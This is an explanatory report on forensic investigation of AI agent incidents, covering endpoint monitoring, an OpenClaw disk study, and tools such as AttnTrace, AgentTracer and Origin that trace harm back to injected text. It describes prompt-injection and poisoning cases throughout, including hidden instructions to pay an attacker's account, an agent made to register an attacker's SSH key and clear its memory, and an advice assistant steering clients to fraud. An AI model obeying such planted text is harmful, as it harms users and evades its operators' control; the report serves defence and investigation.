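### What endpoint products record about agents

Companies that sell endpoint detection have also begun to collect information about agents, but some still identify an agent's activity mainly by process ancestry. For example, a detection rule from Elastic, a security software company, takes alerts from its endpoint product and looks for a known AI tool among the ancestors of the process that triggered each alert.

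In a July 2026 case, Elastic used process, file and network records to reconstruct the activity of Claude Code on a developer's Mac. Shells running under the agent logged in to a public tunnel address and fetched spending figures. Such an address makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. The session also opened a tunnel to a program on the Mac and installed background jobs to keep the tunnels running after the user logged out. Elastic concluded that the records fitted either a user managing a private dashboard remotely with the agent's help or something more serious. The user's request to Claude Code might have settled the question, but the published evidence does not include it.

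In the same case, another tunnel program, ngrok, first appeared under a shell and later under launchd, the macOS process that starts background jobs. Launchd is not a descendant of Claude Code, so process ancestry alone would not connect the later activity to the agent.

Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint collects some of the missing text through hooks, points where an agent lets an outside program inspect what it is doing. According to Microsoft, Defender receives the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs and each tool's response. It runs a quick check for prompt injection at each hook and does not monitor the agent continuously. A November 2026 post in Microsoft's *defender news* announced general availability on Windows, with Claude Code, GitHub Copilot CLI, OpenClaw and ChatGPT Desktop among the supported agents.

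When Defender detects an injection, it raises an alert. According to Microsoft, the alert includes the detection type, severity, affected agent and process tree. Defender also stops the action in block mode, while in audit mode it records the detection and lets the action continue. An alert on a tool's response could direct an investigator to the document that carried the attacker's text, which an ordinary system log would not identify. The alert would not prove that the model followed the attacker's instruction.

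The documentation describes records of detections but does not mention an archive of everything Defender scans. If Defender misses an injection, an investigator may have to look for the injected text elsewhere. Hooks also depend on the agent to pass on its data, whereas AgentSight's probes collect the data without relying on the agent to send it.

Defender also keeps an inventory of agents on Windows and macOS machines. It lists each agent's version, process and user, whether the agent can act without asking for approval, and any configured MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol. According to *The next frontier in endpoint security*, a Microsoft blog post (Shteinberg, 2026), analysts can search this information alongside process, file and network records. Such a search could help establish that an agent was on the machine and able to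 act without approval, even when no alert exists, since discovering an agent does not raise one.

CrowdStrike (2026) makes the broadest claim, promising "a direct causal chain from prompt to runtime behavior and impact" in its September announcement of Falcon Guardian. The company says that, for supported agents, the product connects prompts, tool calls, skills and MCP servers with the system activity that follows. If it works as described, it would give investigators much of what AgentSight collects, in a commercial product that also covers Windows and macOS. The announcement does not explain how Falcon Guardian makes these connections or give error rates.

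## What traces an agent leaves, how long they last and who can reach them

Tools such as AgentSight and Falcon Guardian help only if someone installed them before the incident. Without them, an investigator depends on the records that the agent software saved during normal operation. Gruber and Hilgert set out to list those records for OpenClaw, in what they believe is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant.

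### Comparing disks before and after each action

OpenClaw runs on a user's machine or a rented server. It takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and can run commands, send email and control a browser. Its source code is public, so Gruber and Hilgert first read it to see where OpenClaw might store data.

They then set up a virtual machine running Debian, a version of Linux, and copied its whole disk. They copied the disk again after each action, such as installing OpenClaw, sending it text and voice messages, adding calendar events and starting subagents, temporary helpers that take on part of a task. Software compared each pair of copies and listed the files and folders that had appeared, disappeared, or changed in name, content or timestamp. The researchers filtered out Debian's background activity, opened the remaining files and checked them against what they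 had typed.

Other investigators can use the results to find traces on other computers. If a message always changes one particular file, for example, an examiner knows to look there for messages. The results cover only traces on disk, because the study excluded main memory and network traffic.

### What the study recovered

In the tested version of OpenClaw, nearly all the useful files were in a hidden folder called `.openclaw`. The transcripts, which preserve much of the text the agent received, were the richest source. OpenClaw wrote one transcript file per session, with one record per line. Each tool result included the call's identifier, the output, the time and whether the call had failed. Results from shell commands could also include the running time and the exit code, a number that indicates success or failure.

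Transcripts also help establish who is responsible. Messages sent through Telegram carry a header with the sender's name, handle, account number and the time, so an investigator can see which account made a request. But the user may not have seen everything in the transcript, because with some providers, including Google, OpenClaw forwards only the model's final text and leaves out the reasoning and tool calls. A destructive command in the transcript is therefore poor evidence that the user knew about it.

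Configuration backups show what the agent could do at an earlier date. OpenClaw keeps its settings in `openclaw.json` and saves older copies, each with the time of its last change. An investigator can approximate the settings in force during an incident by using the most recent copy from before it. Comparing successive copies can show, for example, that someone loosened the rules on who may send the agent messages.

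Memory files are harder to date because they show what the agent has stored now, which may differ from what it had stored last month. When the agent reads or edits a memory file with its own tools, the transcript records the text, so an investigator can rebuild earlier versions from it. This fails if the user or another program edited the file directly.

The study also recovered the definitions of scheduled jobs and a history of each job's runs, which an examiner can use to identify actions that no user had just requested. When the main agent starts a subagent, the main agent's transcript records the call, including the subagent's instructions and session identifier. In the subagent's own transcript, those instructions have the role "user", even though the main agent wrote them, so an examiner who opened only that file could easily attribute them to a person. OpenClaw also kept a short register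 of subagents. It could remove an entry an hour after creating it, but the subagent's transcript often lasted longer.

### Five classes of artifact, and two other programs

Forensic specialists call a recoverable trace an artifact. Gruber and Hilgert sort an agent's artifacts into five classes, which they call planes. A single transcript can belong to several planes because it contains reasoning, messages and actions.

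To see whether the classes suit other software, they used them to sort the published findings of two earlier studies. One was about AutoGen, a Microsoft framework in which several agents work on a task by sending each other messages. The other, by Dragonas, Lambrinoudakis and Nakoutis, was about the ChatGPT mobile app, which was then a chat program, not an agent.

| Class | OpenClaw | AutoGen | ChatGPT mobile app |
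|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition: how the agent thinks | Reasoning traces and changes of model | No reasoning traces; fragments of responses in memory, for some tasks | No reasoning traces; the model version only |
| Identity and configuration: what the agent is and could do | Settings, persona files, provider credentials | Agent definitions and model settings in the user's script; the installed library | Preferences, account and device identifiers, custom instructions |
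| Knowledge and recall: what the agent knows | Memory files, user profile, search index | Conversation in main memory only | Saved conversations |
| Communication: how information gets in and out | Messages, attachments, channel settings | Encrypted traffic to OpenAI | Messages, voice recordings, uploaded files |
| Actions and effects: what the agent did | Tool calls and results, scheduled jobs, subagent records | None recovered | Almost none |

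The ChatGPT column is as expected, because a chat app that runs no tools on the phone has no actions to record, and any reasoning by the model happens on OpenAI's servers. The device can still hold good evidence of what a person asked and what the model replied. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025) reports that chat history and traces of use were recoverable even after deletion.

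The AutoGen column needs more care because AutoGen agents do act. In *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen*, Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues (2024) gave a pair of agents three tasks on a Windows virtual machine: a program to count prime numbers, a marketing email, and examples of C++ code that might crash. They stopped each run after three messages, then examined the disk, main memory and captured network traffic.

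Walker and colleagues found that the disk showed when someone had installed AutoGen, and that network traffic showed connections to the model's servers. The conversation itself sometimes turned up in memory. An AutoGen logging function would have recorded much more, but its developers had deprecated it by the version under test. The researchers could identify the user's first prompt from the script, but they generally could not tell whether a person or an agent had written the later prompts.

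The cells are empty because AutoGen kept little and because, as Gruber and Hilgert point out, the earlier researchers were not looking for reasoning traces or structured records of actions. I think a checklist of five classes is useful in practice mainly because it should make such omissions less likely.

The evidence that the five classes are complete is weaker. Everything in both studies fitted into them, but the classes are so broad that almost any record would, and Gruber and Hilgert call the comparison preliminary.

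### What disappears, and when

OpenClaw's runtime logs, which record events such as the start and end of each tool call, had the shortest guaranteed lifetime because the software deletes log files more than 24 hours old. In the version that Gruber and Hilgert tested, this cleanup ran early in startup, so an investigator who restarted OpenClaw to examine it could destroy the older logs.

Other storage arrangements have changed since the study. According to OpenClaw's *Session state on disk*, each agent's transcripts now go into its own database, and the running program no longer uses any old transcript files left on disk. OpenClaw's *Database-first state refactor* describes the same move for scheduled jobs and subagent records. An examiner who follows the study's file paths on a current installation might find an old transcript and miss the one in use. The database writes changes to a separate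 file first, so a copy of the main database file alone may lack the latest events.

The defaults in OpenClaw's *Store maintenance and retention* and related documentation give an investigator very different amounts of time:

| Record in current versions | Default lifetime |
|---|---|
| Runtime logs | 24 hours |
| Sessions that scheduled jobs run separately | 24 hours |
| Run history of scheduled jobs | 7 days |
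| Captured prompts and context | 14 days, or less if they exceed a size limit |
| Audit history, without message content | 30 days |
| Ordinary sessions | OpenClaw archives them after 30 days and keeps the transcript |
| Archives of deleted sessions | No age limit, but OpenClaw may remove them to save space |

The second row matters when an attacker gets the agent to schedule a nightly task that runs in its own session. A week later, the run history may still show that the task ran, but the detailed session from the first night will be gone unless OpenClaw archived its transcript.

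### The context window and the reasoning

Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw did not store the context window as it was when the model produced a response. The transcript held the conversation, but the model also received instructions, memory files and tool definitions, any of which could have changed by the time of the examination. OpenClaw sometimes saved a report listing the files it had inserted into the context, but the report could be missing or describe only the latest state. If an injection arrived through a memory file, an examiner might therefore find none of the attacker's text.

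Later versions close much of the gap. OpenClaw's *Trajectory bundles* describes a recorder, on by default, that saves the prompt, the system prompt (the general instructions at the start) and the compiled context for each run. It keeps only the most recent 10 MiB of events per session, and it cuts any text longer than about 65,000 characters and marks the cut. The saved copy of a long web page could therefore lack the paragraph that carried the attack, and if the agent keeps working afterwards, newer events could replace the record of the attack. Anyone who can change the program's startup settings can turn the recorder off.

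The record of the model's reasoning can be incomplete because OpenClaw can save only what the model provider returns. Some models return their full reasoning as text, while Claude and Gemini return summaries, along with encrypted data that the investigator cannot read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash comprehensive and useful, but they caution that such summaries may not faithfully describe what produced the answer.

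When a company exports OpenClaw's records to a central monitoring system, OpenClaw leaves out system prompts and the model's thinking, even if the export is set to include message content. The exported records are therefore less complete than those on the machine.

### When two records disagree

The runtime logs and the transcript both identify tool calls, and Gruber and Hilgert suggest comparing the two records. Suppose the log shows a shell command that started at 10:14 and finished two seconds later, along with the call's identifier, but the transcript for the same session goes straight from the user's question to the model's answer. Someone may have removed the call from the transcript. The researchers released a free tool that makes this comparison and flags discrepancies.

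A discrepancy of this kind is stronger evidence that the command ran than that anyone tampered with the transcript, because a crash or a storage fault might also have prevented OpenClaw from saving the entry. A call that appears in the transcript but not in the logs means little once the logs have expired. Agreement between the two doesn't prove that either is accurate, since an attacker with control of the user's account could probably alter both.

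OpenClaw has since added a third record to compare. *Audit history* describes a ledger of when agent runs and tool actions started and finished, without the arguments or the output. Entries last 30 days, so the ledger can expose a missing call long after the runtime logs have gone. But the software writes to it on a best-effort basis and may drop entries when the queue is full or the program crashes, so according to the documentation, the absence of an entry proves nothing.

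### One reminder, two sets of traces

Forensic maps of ordinary software rely on an action leaving the same traces every time. If a program always creates a certain file when a user sets a reminder, and that file has never existed, the user probably never set a reminder.

When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited `HEARTBEAT.md`, a file of tasks that the agent checks periodically. The choice depended on the context that the model received. An examiner who looked only for scheduled jobs could wrongly conclude that the user had never asked for a reminder.

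The researchers fixed every condition they could control, but OpenClaw still behaved differently between runs. They say this is because the model selects its output partly at random, the context changes as memory and files change, and outside services return different responses. Settings, credentials and folder layout stayed the same between runs, while the agent's reasoning, choice of tools and notes to itself varied. An investigator can therefore treat settings, credentials and folder layout much like evidence from ordinary software, but needs to consider several possible traces for any action that the model chose.

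The same variation limits what investigators can learn by rerunning an incident. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) points out that users of Claude Code and Codex, for example, cannot set the random seed and so cannot replay a session exactly.

### Three levels of access

Gruber and Hilgert had the whole disk. Many investigators have much less, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that this should determine how an investigation proceeds. They define three levels by what the investigator can obtain:

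- White-box access includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its training data and the records of how its developer built it. The developer of the model usually has this.
- Grey-box access covers the deployed system but not the inside of the model: logs, prompts, tool calls, settings and the retrieval store, a collection of documents that the software searches for material to add to a prompt. A company that builds on someone else's model usually has this.
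- Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. A regulator called in afterwards may start with no more than this.

The two researchers acknowledge that real cases are messier. A company may have the logs but not the system prompt, or the prompts but not an old copy of the retrieval store.

The evidence is often more spread out when an agent is hosted. Claude Tag, for example, works inside an organisation's connected tools. According to Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done*, its actions appear in each tool's audit log under the agent's service accounts. The separate accounts make it easier to distinguish the agent's actions from an employee's, but an investigator may have to collect logs from several services. The investigator also needs a suitable role, such as Admin, to open Anthropic's review page.

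### Nine layers, from seconds to years

Investigators of ordinary computers collect the evidence that will vanish soonest first. They copy the main memory before the disk, for example, because switching off the machine erases the memory. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an equivalent order of volatility for AI systems, beginning with the most fleeting:

1. Accelerator memory, which holds the model's intermediate calculations on the chips that run it. The next request may overwrite it, and recovery is mostly an aspiration with current tools.
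2. The assembled context window. It usually vanishes with the request unless someone has logged or intercepted it.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit, which an investigator can recover only if a capture was already running.
4. The main memory of the host computer, including the running agent software. Ordinary forensic tools can copy it but do not yet interpret agent software well.
5. Logs of requests and responses, where the operator has turned logging on.
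6. The retrieval store, which changes whenever someone adds, removes or re-indexes a document.
7. Saved records of the agent's actions, and agent memory.
8. The model's weights and checkpoints, which are copies saved during training.
9. The training data and the history of how the developer produced the model.

This order is a rule of thumb, and a product's retention settings are a better guide to what an investigator should copy first. On a current OpenClaw installation, for example, the session from a scheduled job (layer 7) might last a day, while a company's retrieval store (layer 6) might go unchanged for months. Operators can also make some evidence last longer. OpenClaw's recorder saves part of layer 2 to a file, and legal duties to keep logs, such as those in the EU AI Act, make layer 5 more likely to exist.

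The party that first suffers harm often lacks the evidence to explain it. Evidence in the first few layers of the list survives only if someone arranged to capture it before the incident. The last two layers are stable, but the model's developer holds them. A company that discovers the harm may have only the layers in between, and its customers may have only the messages they received.

### Three investigators and a dishonest adviser

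Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented case. A financial advice firm gives its clients an assistant that runs on another company's model. The assistant can search a retrieval store, consult each client's history and carry out transactions, subject to policy checks. Over several weeks it steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be a prompt injection, a corrupted document in the retrieval store, an update to the model, a weakness in the policy checks, or poisoned fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning is later training that adapts a model to a purpose, and poisoned data contains harmful examples.

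The firm has grey-box access and compares the prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and policy logs. The suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and the policy checks ran as configured. This narrows the possibilities, and the firm reaches a medium-confidence finding about its own part of the system.

The model's provider has white-box access. It uses training-data attribution, a set of methods for estimating which training examples most influenced an output, and links the behaviour to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate this finding as high confidence.

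The regulator begins with the reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over. It builds a surrogate model that imitates the original and uses it to show that the harmful behaviour is systematic. It cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or in the text the model received. It also cannot test the version that advised the clients, because the provider has since updated the model. The regulator therefore has low confidence in its conclusion.

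To address the regulator's last problem, the researchers propose model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped record that would tie an observed behaviour to the exact model version, settings, retrieval store and serving conditions that produced it. A version name in a log is not enough, because an outsider cannot check whether the provider changed something without changing the name. With attestation, the regulator could establish whether the model now available is the one that caused the harm. To test the old version, the regulator would still need the provider to have kept it.

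The case shows how access changes the available methods, but the researchers assigned the confidence levels by judgement, not measurement. The "high" rating is also hard to reconcile with their warning that training-data attribution is often approximate, is hard for others to reproduce, and should be treated as an indicator, not proof. A provider investigating its own model may also have a stake in the result.

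More importantly for attacks through text, the ranking depends on the cause. If the training data was poisoned, the provider is better placed to investigate because it holds the data. If a client's email had contained a hidden instruction, the best evidence would have been that email and the context window it entered. The firm could hold both if it kept its logs, and the model's weights would not reveal what the email said. A grey-box investigator with complete records might then reach a firmer conclusion than a white-box investigator without them.

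Nobody has yet tested the framework on a body of real investigations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow "a first scaffold, not a validated standard", and some of its steps, particularly preserving evidence with black-box access, rely on capabilities that are not yet mature.

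## Tracing a harmful action back to the text that caused it

A company that saved its agent's context window may have the attacker's sentence somewhere among tens of thousands of words. Researchers have built tools that search for the cause of an incident without rerunning it. AttnTrace searches the text the model received, AgentTracer searches the agent's recorded decisions, and Origin searches the application's code.

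All of these methods start from an output or action already known to be bad. *PIShield* (2025), a paper on detecting injections, points out that this kind of analysis first needs a sign that malicious text influenced the output. An investigator might get that sign from a customer's complaint or a payment to a stranger.

### Ranking passages by attention

In each layer of a language model, components called attention heads gather information for every token from the tokens before it. A head gives each of those earlier tokens a weight, and tokens with larger weights contribute more to the result. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses these weights to estimate which passages contributed most to a response.

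AttnTrace splits the context into passages, usually of 100 words, and adds the recorded response at the end. It passes the whole text through the model and reads the weights, without asking for a new response. For each context token *i*, it calculates an average weight:

*a*(*i*) = [sum of *w*(*l*, *h*, *i*, *j*) over all layers *l*, heads *h* and response tokens *j*] ÷ (*L* × *H* × *M*)

Here *w*(*l*, *h*, *i*, *j*) is the weight that head *h* in layer *l* gives to context token *i* when processing response token *j*. *L* is the number of layers, *H* the number of heads in each layer and *M* the number of tokens in the response.

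AttnTrace averages only the five highest values of *a*(*i*) in each passage, because the researchers found that a passage's weight tends to fall on a few tokens, such as full stops, and that the weights on the rest are noisy.

In an invented example, two passages have ten tokens each. The first contains a hidden instruction to pay account X. Two of its tokens have average weights of 0.030 and 0.020, and the other eight have 0.001 each. The second contains a supplier's delivery terms, and every token in it has an average weight of 0.007.

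| Passage | Average of all ten tokens | Average of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 0.0058 | 0.0106 |
| Delivery terms | 0.0070 | 0.0070 |

A plain average puts the delivery terms first, while AttnTrace's average puts the hidden instruction first.

Repeating the instruction could hide it again, because the model may divide its attention between the copies. If a second copy halved the first one's score to 0.0053, the delivery terms would rank first. To counter this, AttnTrace scores 30 random samples of the context, each containing 40% of the passages, and averages each passage's score over the samples that include it. About 60% of the samples that include one copy leave out the other, and in those the remaining copy would score about 0.0106 again. Its average would be about 0.0085, enough to rank first again. Real scores would also shift as other passages dropped out. AttnTrace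 then reports the five passages with the highest average scores.

### How often AttnTrace finds planted text

Wang, Geng and colleagues tested AttnTrace on six public datasets. In three of them, they chose five random places in each context and inserted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer. The average context length in these three datasets ranged from about 10,600 to 18,400 words. In the other three, they added five false documents per question to a database of millions of texts, from which the system retrieved 50 texts for the model.

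The table compares AttnTrace with TracLLM, an earlier tool from the same group. TracLLM measures how the probability of the response changes when the model receives different combinations of passages. Precision is the share of reported passages that contained planted text, and recall is the share of planted passages that the tool reported. Both tools used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

| Dataset | Planted text | AttnTrace precision / recall | Time | TracLLM precision / recall | Time |
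|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Instructions | 99% / 81% | 22 s | 94% / 77% | 404 s |
| NarrativeQA | Instructions | 96% / 85% | 44 s | 96% / 84% | 645 s |
| QMSum | Instructions | 99% / 78% | 19 s | 98% / 77% | 359 s |
| NQ | False documents | 96% / 96% | 9 s | 89% / 89% | 144 s |
| HotpotQA | False documents | 95% / 95% | 8 s | 80% / 80% | 135 s |
| MS-MARCO | False documents | 89% / 89% | 6 s | 78% / 79% | 96 s |

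Recall is lower for the instructions because AttnTrace reports only five passages, and there were often more than five to find, since an instruction that straddles two passages counts as two. When there are fewer than five to find, reporting five lowers precision instead. Precision was 69% with three planted instructions in MuSiQue. AttnTrace would also report five passages if nobody had attacked the system.

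AttnTrace is much faster than TracLLM, but a simpler method was faster still and nearly as accurate on the planted instructions. The simpler method gives the model one passage at a time and measures how likely the recorded response becomes. AttnTrace is more useful when no single passage is enough to produce the response. In one test, the researchers split each instruction into four fragments and scattered them through the context. AttnTrace's precision was between 78% and 84%, while that of RAGOrigin, a tool that scores each passage separately, was about 33%. The researchers had to remove the user's instruction for this test because recent models are fairly resistant to such attacks.

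An investigator usually cannot read the attention weights of a closed model such as GPT-5. Wang, Geng and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5's context and response to Llama-3.1-8B and used Llama's attention weights to trace the response back to passages in the context. With three planted instructions, precision was 68% and recall 92%, almost the same as when Llama had written the response itself. Removing the five passages this method identified cut the attack's success rate against GPT-5 from 60% to zero. Results were similar for closed models from Google and Anthropic.

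These results are encouraging for companies that use closed models, but the planted instructions contained the wrong answer word for word, so almost any model could connect the two. If two emails had asked a finance agent for the same payment, an investigator could use Llama's weights to study which email Llama relied on, but the closed model might have relied on the other one.

Researchers testing AttnTrace planted three malicious records in the memory of a healthcare agent, which retrieved 50 records for each query. AttnTrace found between 94% and 100% of the planted records, depending on how they were written. It also found a real instruction, hidden in an 18,350-word research paper, that told AI reviewers to recommend acceptance. GPT-4o-mini had written a favourable review of the paper, and AttnTrace took 36 seconds to rank the passage containing the instruction first.

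### Following the drift from the user's request

An attack on an agent can take several steps, mixed in with ordinary work. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a GitHub repository. The release page contains a malicious instruction. The agent does the job, but it also registers an attacker's SSH key, fetches email, verifies the GitHub account and clears its working memory. An auditor who notices only the cleared memory needs to find out about the key, because the attacker could still use it.

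The tool calls that fetch the email and clear the memory take no parameters, so they have no file name or address in common with the call that registered the key. AgentTracer connects the steps through the agent's reasoning trace:

1. It finds the tool call that matches the known bad action and takes the part of the log between that call and the nearest earlier user request.
2. A language model reads each recorded decision and extracts the material the agent relied on, the action it intended and the result it expected. AgentTracer matches each intention with a tool call that succeeded.
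3. It builds a detailed description of what the user authorised, using the request and a set of general rules about operations such as reading, deleting and sending.
4. It compares each tool call with that description and marks any call with an unauthorised action, the wrong target or a broken condition.
5. It follows the marked calls backwards from the bad action. If the trail ends at outside material, such as a web page, AgentTracer reports an injection and gives its injection point, the log line where the material entered the context.

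For the third step, suppose a user asks the agent to summarise a payroll file if the total exceeds $1 million, and to send only the summary to an outside auditor. The request implies permission to find and read the file, but not to send the file itself or to send the summary to anyone but the auditor.

If the trail in the last step doesn't end at outside material, AgentTracer does not report an injection, because the agent may have misunderstood the request.

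Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 logs of successful attacks, which they mixed with five months of ordinary records from Codex. Ordinary tool calls outnumbered those in a typical attack by about 3,000 to one. AgentTracer identified the exact injection point in 94% of cases. On average, it recovered 90% of the malicious calls, and 94% of the calls it reported belonged to the attack.

In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, AgentTracer found the injection point in 94%, against 76% for the best of five other tracing methods. Codex found the point in 70% when the researchers had it investigate the logs directly. The researchers had to rebuild some of the competing tools from published descriptions, so the comparison is less certain than AgentTracer's own results.

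Every log in these tests contained a successful attack, so a tool that always attributed harm to an injection would have had a perfect detection rate. The researchers also checked 100 logs without injections, where AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%) as drift. They didn't run the full trace on those logs, so it is unclear how often AgentTracer would attribute harm to an injection when a user's instruction or the model's mistake caused it.

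An investigator may not have the reasoning trace. The closest test of this situation replaced AgentTracer's graph of decisions with one that linked tool calls in the order they happened. Accuracy at finding the injection point fell from 91% to 74%, and the share of malicious calls recovered fell from 90% to 59%. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign of how the tool would perform without reasoning records, but it is only a rough guide because the records were still in the logs. Accuracy fell even lower, to 64%, in a separate test where a language model judged each step directly against the user's request, without the detailed description of what the user had authorised.

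If an attack passed through memory and the trail ends at a stored item, an investigator can search older logs for the tool call that wrote that item and continue the trace from there. In an exploratory test on 45 attacks that crossed sessions, AgentTracer found the injection point in more than 85%. Yao and colleagues left this result out of their formal evaluation because the sample was too small and covered too few situations.

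### Using the application's code

Some AI applications keep logs too sparse for either method. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a case in which a user of GPT-Researcher, an application that writes research reports, complains that one report contains false information. The application's trajectory log, a record of its main steps, lists the research plan, the web pages visited and the requests to the model provider. The analyst can use it to rule out a mistake by the model and manipulated web pages, which leaves a poisoned document in the user's knowledge base as the remaining explanation. But the log does not show which part of the program read the document.

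Taint analysis of the source code can help. It marks data from a possible source as suspect and follows it through the program's variables without running the program. In GPT-Researcher, 1,895 function calls could have brought in outside data. Comparing the code with the log still left 1,518, which Cai and colleagues estimate would take hours to check by hand.

Origin groups the application's functions by purpose, such as receiving messages, retrieving stored information, assembling prompts, and planning or acting. The developers first label the functions that read or write external or stored data, and rules extend those labels to the rest of the code. The analyst can then search for routes that lead from the knowledge base into a prompt and on to the application's actions. This leaves a much smaller graph, in which the analyst picks a likely start and end point and searches for the exact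 routes between them.

In the GPT-Researcher case, the search led to `loader.load()`, the call that reads documents from the knowledge base. If a log had recorded the call's inputs, the analyst could have identified the poisoned file. Even without that record, the developers can use Origin's result to see where to add logging for the next incident.

Poisoning attacks often take two runs of the program, one that stores the malicious text and a later one that retrieves it. In an attack on Quivr, a chat assistant, the attacker sent a message that the application saved in its chat history. When another user asked a question, Quivr retrieved the message and gave a manipulated answer. The analyst traced the answer back to a call that read from the `chat_history` table, then used Origin again to find how data could enter that table, which led to the function that receives chat messages. The table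 connected the two routes, although no single run had followed both.

This is good evidence of how the attack could have entered, but every chat message takes the same route. To find the attacker's message, the investigator would still need the stored history or a log of incoming messages.

Cai and colleagues used Origin on eight attacks across five open-source applications and found the correct entry point each time. The first query removed between 64% and 94% of the program variables from the search. Three existing code analysers succeeded in only one of 24 attempts, even though they were given both ends of the route in advance. The researchers ran Origin themselves, so these case studies don't show how well an outside investigator would do with an unfamiliar incident.

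Origin suits applications whose code fixes the order of the main steps. Cai and colleagues exclude agents such as OpenClaw, where the model chooses each step while the program runs. Such an agent's code contains routes between many tools but doesn't show which routes the model took. Origin did work on SWE-agent, a coding agent whose model also chooses its steps in a loop, because the attack entered before the loop began and did its damage after it ended.

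### What happens when records are missing

| Tool | What it needs | What it finds | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | The context, the response and a model with readable attention weights | Passages that may have influenced the response | If the attacker's text is missing, the tool ranks only innocent passages. If the original model is closed, an open one must stand in |
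| AgentTracer | The user's request, the reasoning trace, tool calls and their results | The steps of the attack and the log line where it entered | Without the request, there is nothing to measure drift against. Without the reasoning trace, links between steps may be lost |
| Origin | The source code, developers' labels and a trajectory log | The function call that let the text in | Without the code, the tool cannot run. Without the log, the analyst cannot tell which possible route the program took |

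Missing text is an especially serious problem for AttnTrace because its output doesn't show that anything is missing. If OpenClaw's recorder had cut the attacker's paragraph from a long web page, for example, AttnTrace would still return five passages. AgentTracer can fail in a similar way if someone has edited the log, since Yao and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot edit it.

### Whether the text changed the action

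Finding an instruction in the context does not show that the model followed it. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses attention weights to select passages and then asks a second model whether they contain an injection. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to pay an electricity bill, and the context contains a planted instruction to send money to another account. The monitor correctly reports the instruction, but the agent's action at that point is a harmless tool call about dates.

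A high attention weight also doesn't prove that a piece of text caused the action. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased the attention that small language models gave to articles, prepositions and punctuation marks by 16% to 24%. Two models behaved no differently, a third showed early signs of getting worse, and the effects on a fourth roughly cancelled out. AttnTrace's scores often depend on punctuation marks, so this finding is a reason not to treat the scores as measures of cause. It is weaker evidence against AttnTrace's rankings, because the experiment didn't involve injected instructions, and removing the passages that AttnTrace reported stopped most attacks.

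AgentTracer offers a different kind of evidence, the agent's reasoning trace. If the trace refers to a web page just before an action the user never authorised, the page is a likely cause. But matching the trace with a tool call confirms only that the agent carried out the stated intention. Something other than the page may have caused that intention.

The method could also miss the payment to account X. When a user asks an agent to pay a bill, AgentTracer lets the bill supply the payee and the amount, because the agent could not pay it otherwise. If a hidden line in the bill names account X, AgentTracer might treat the payment as authorised and find no drift to follow.

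More direct evidence comes from changing the suspect text and observing the effect. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the inside of language models, calls this the gold standard for finding causes, though it takes a lot of computation. *ActGuard* (2026) does this for agents by hiding one piece of text at a time and measuring how much the chosen tool's lead over a plausible alternative shrinks. A large drop suggests that the text influenced the choice. However, an attacker can leave the tool unchanged and alter only an address or a command. The finance agent would have used its payment tool with or without the hidden line, so a test there would have to measure the line's effect on the account number.

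## Testing a suspected cause by replaying the incident

Tools such as AttnTrace can identify a passage that may have caused an agent's action. An investigator can test the suspicion by replay, running the recorded incident again either unchanged or with one element altered. If the harm usually recurs with the passage present and rarely without it, the passage probably contributed to it.

### Comparing runs with and without the suspect text

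Models choose their output partly at random, so the investigator has to run each version many times and compare how often the harm occurs. Sardianos and colleagues use this comparison in HANSARD, their proposed design for investigating groups of agents. The effect of an element X is:

effect of X = P(harm) − P(harm with X removed)

Take the agent that sent a supplier the customer list after reading an instruction in white type. Suppose the visible part of the message also asked which customers were expecting deliveries, so the agent might have sent the list anyway. The investigator replays the session in an isolated copy of the system, where no real email can leave:

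| Version | Replays | List sent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20 | 18 | 0.90 |
| White line removed | 20 | 2 | 0.10 |

The estimated effect is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, and a standard formula for the difference between two proportions gives a 95% range of 0.52 to 0.90. If each version were replayed only five times, and the list were sent in four replays of the first and one of the second, the estimate would be 0.60 with a range of about 0 to 0.83, so the result could be chance. Sardianos and colleagues would accept an element as a cause only if the bottom of the range is above a threshold that the investigator states with the finding.

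These figures describe repeated runs, but they also limit what can be said about the incident, which happened once. If the estimates are right, 90% of runs with the line end in harm, and at most 10% would have ended in harm without it. So at most one in nine of the harmful runs would have ended in harm without the line.

A single rerun can mislead. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed simulated attacks up to the point where the agent read the injection, then let the agent continue several times from there. For most of the models they tested, two runs from the same point had the same outcome 90% to 99% of the time when the model acted without first writing out its reasoning, but only 65% to 94% of the time with reasoning switched on. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, needed 3 to 11 runs on three of the four groups of tasks before the majority result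 had a 90% chance of matching the more likely outcome.

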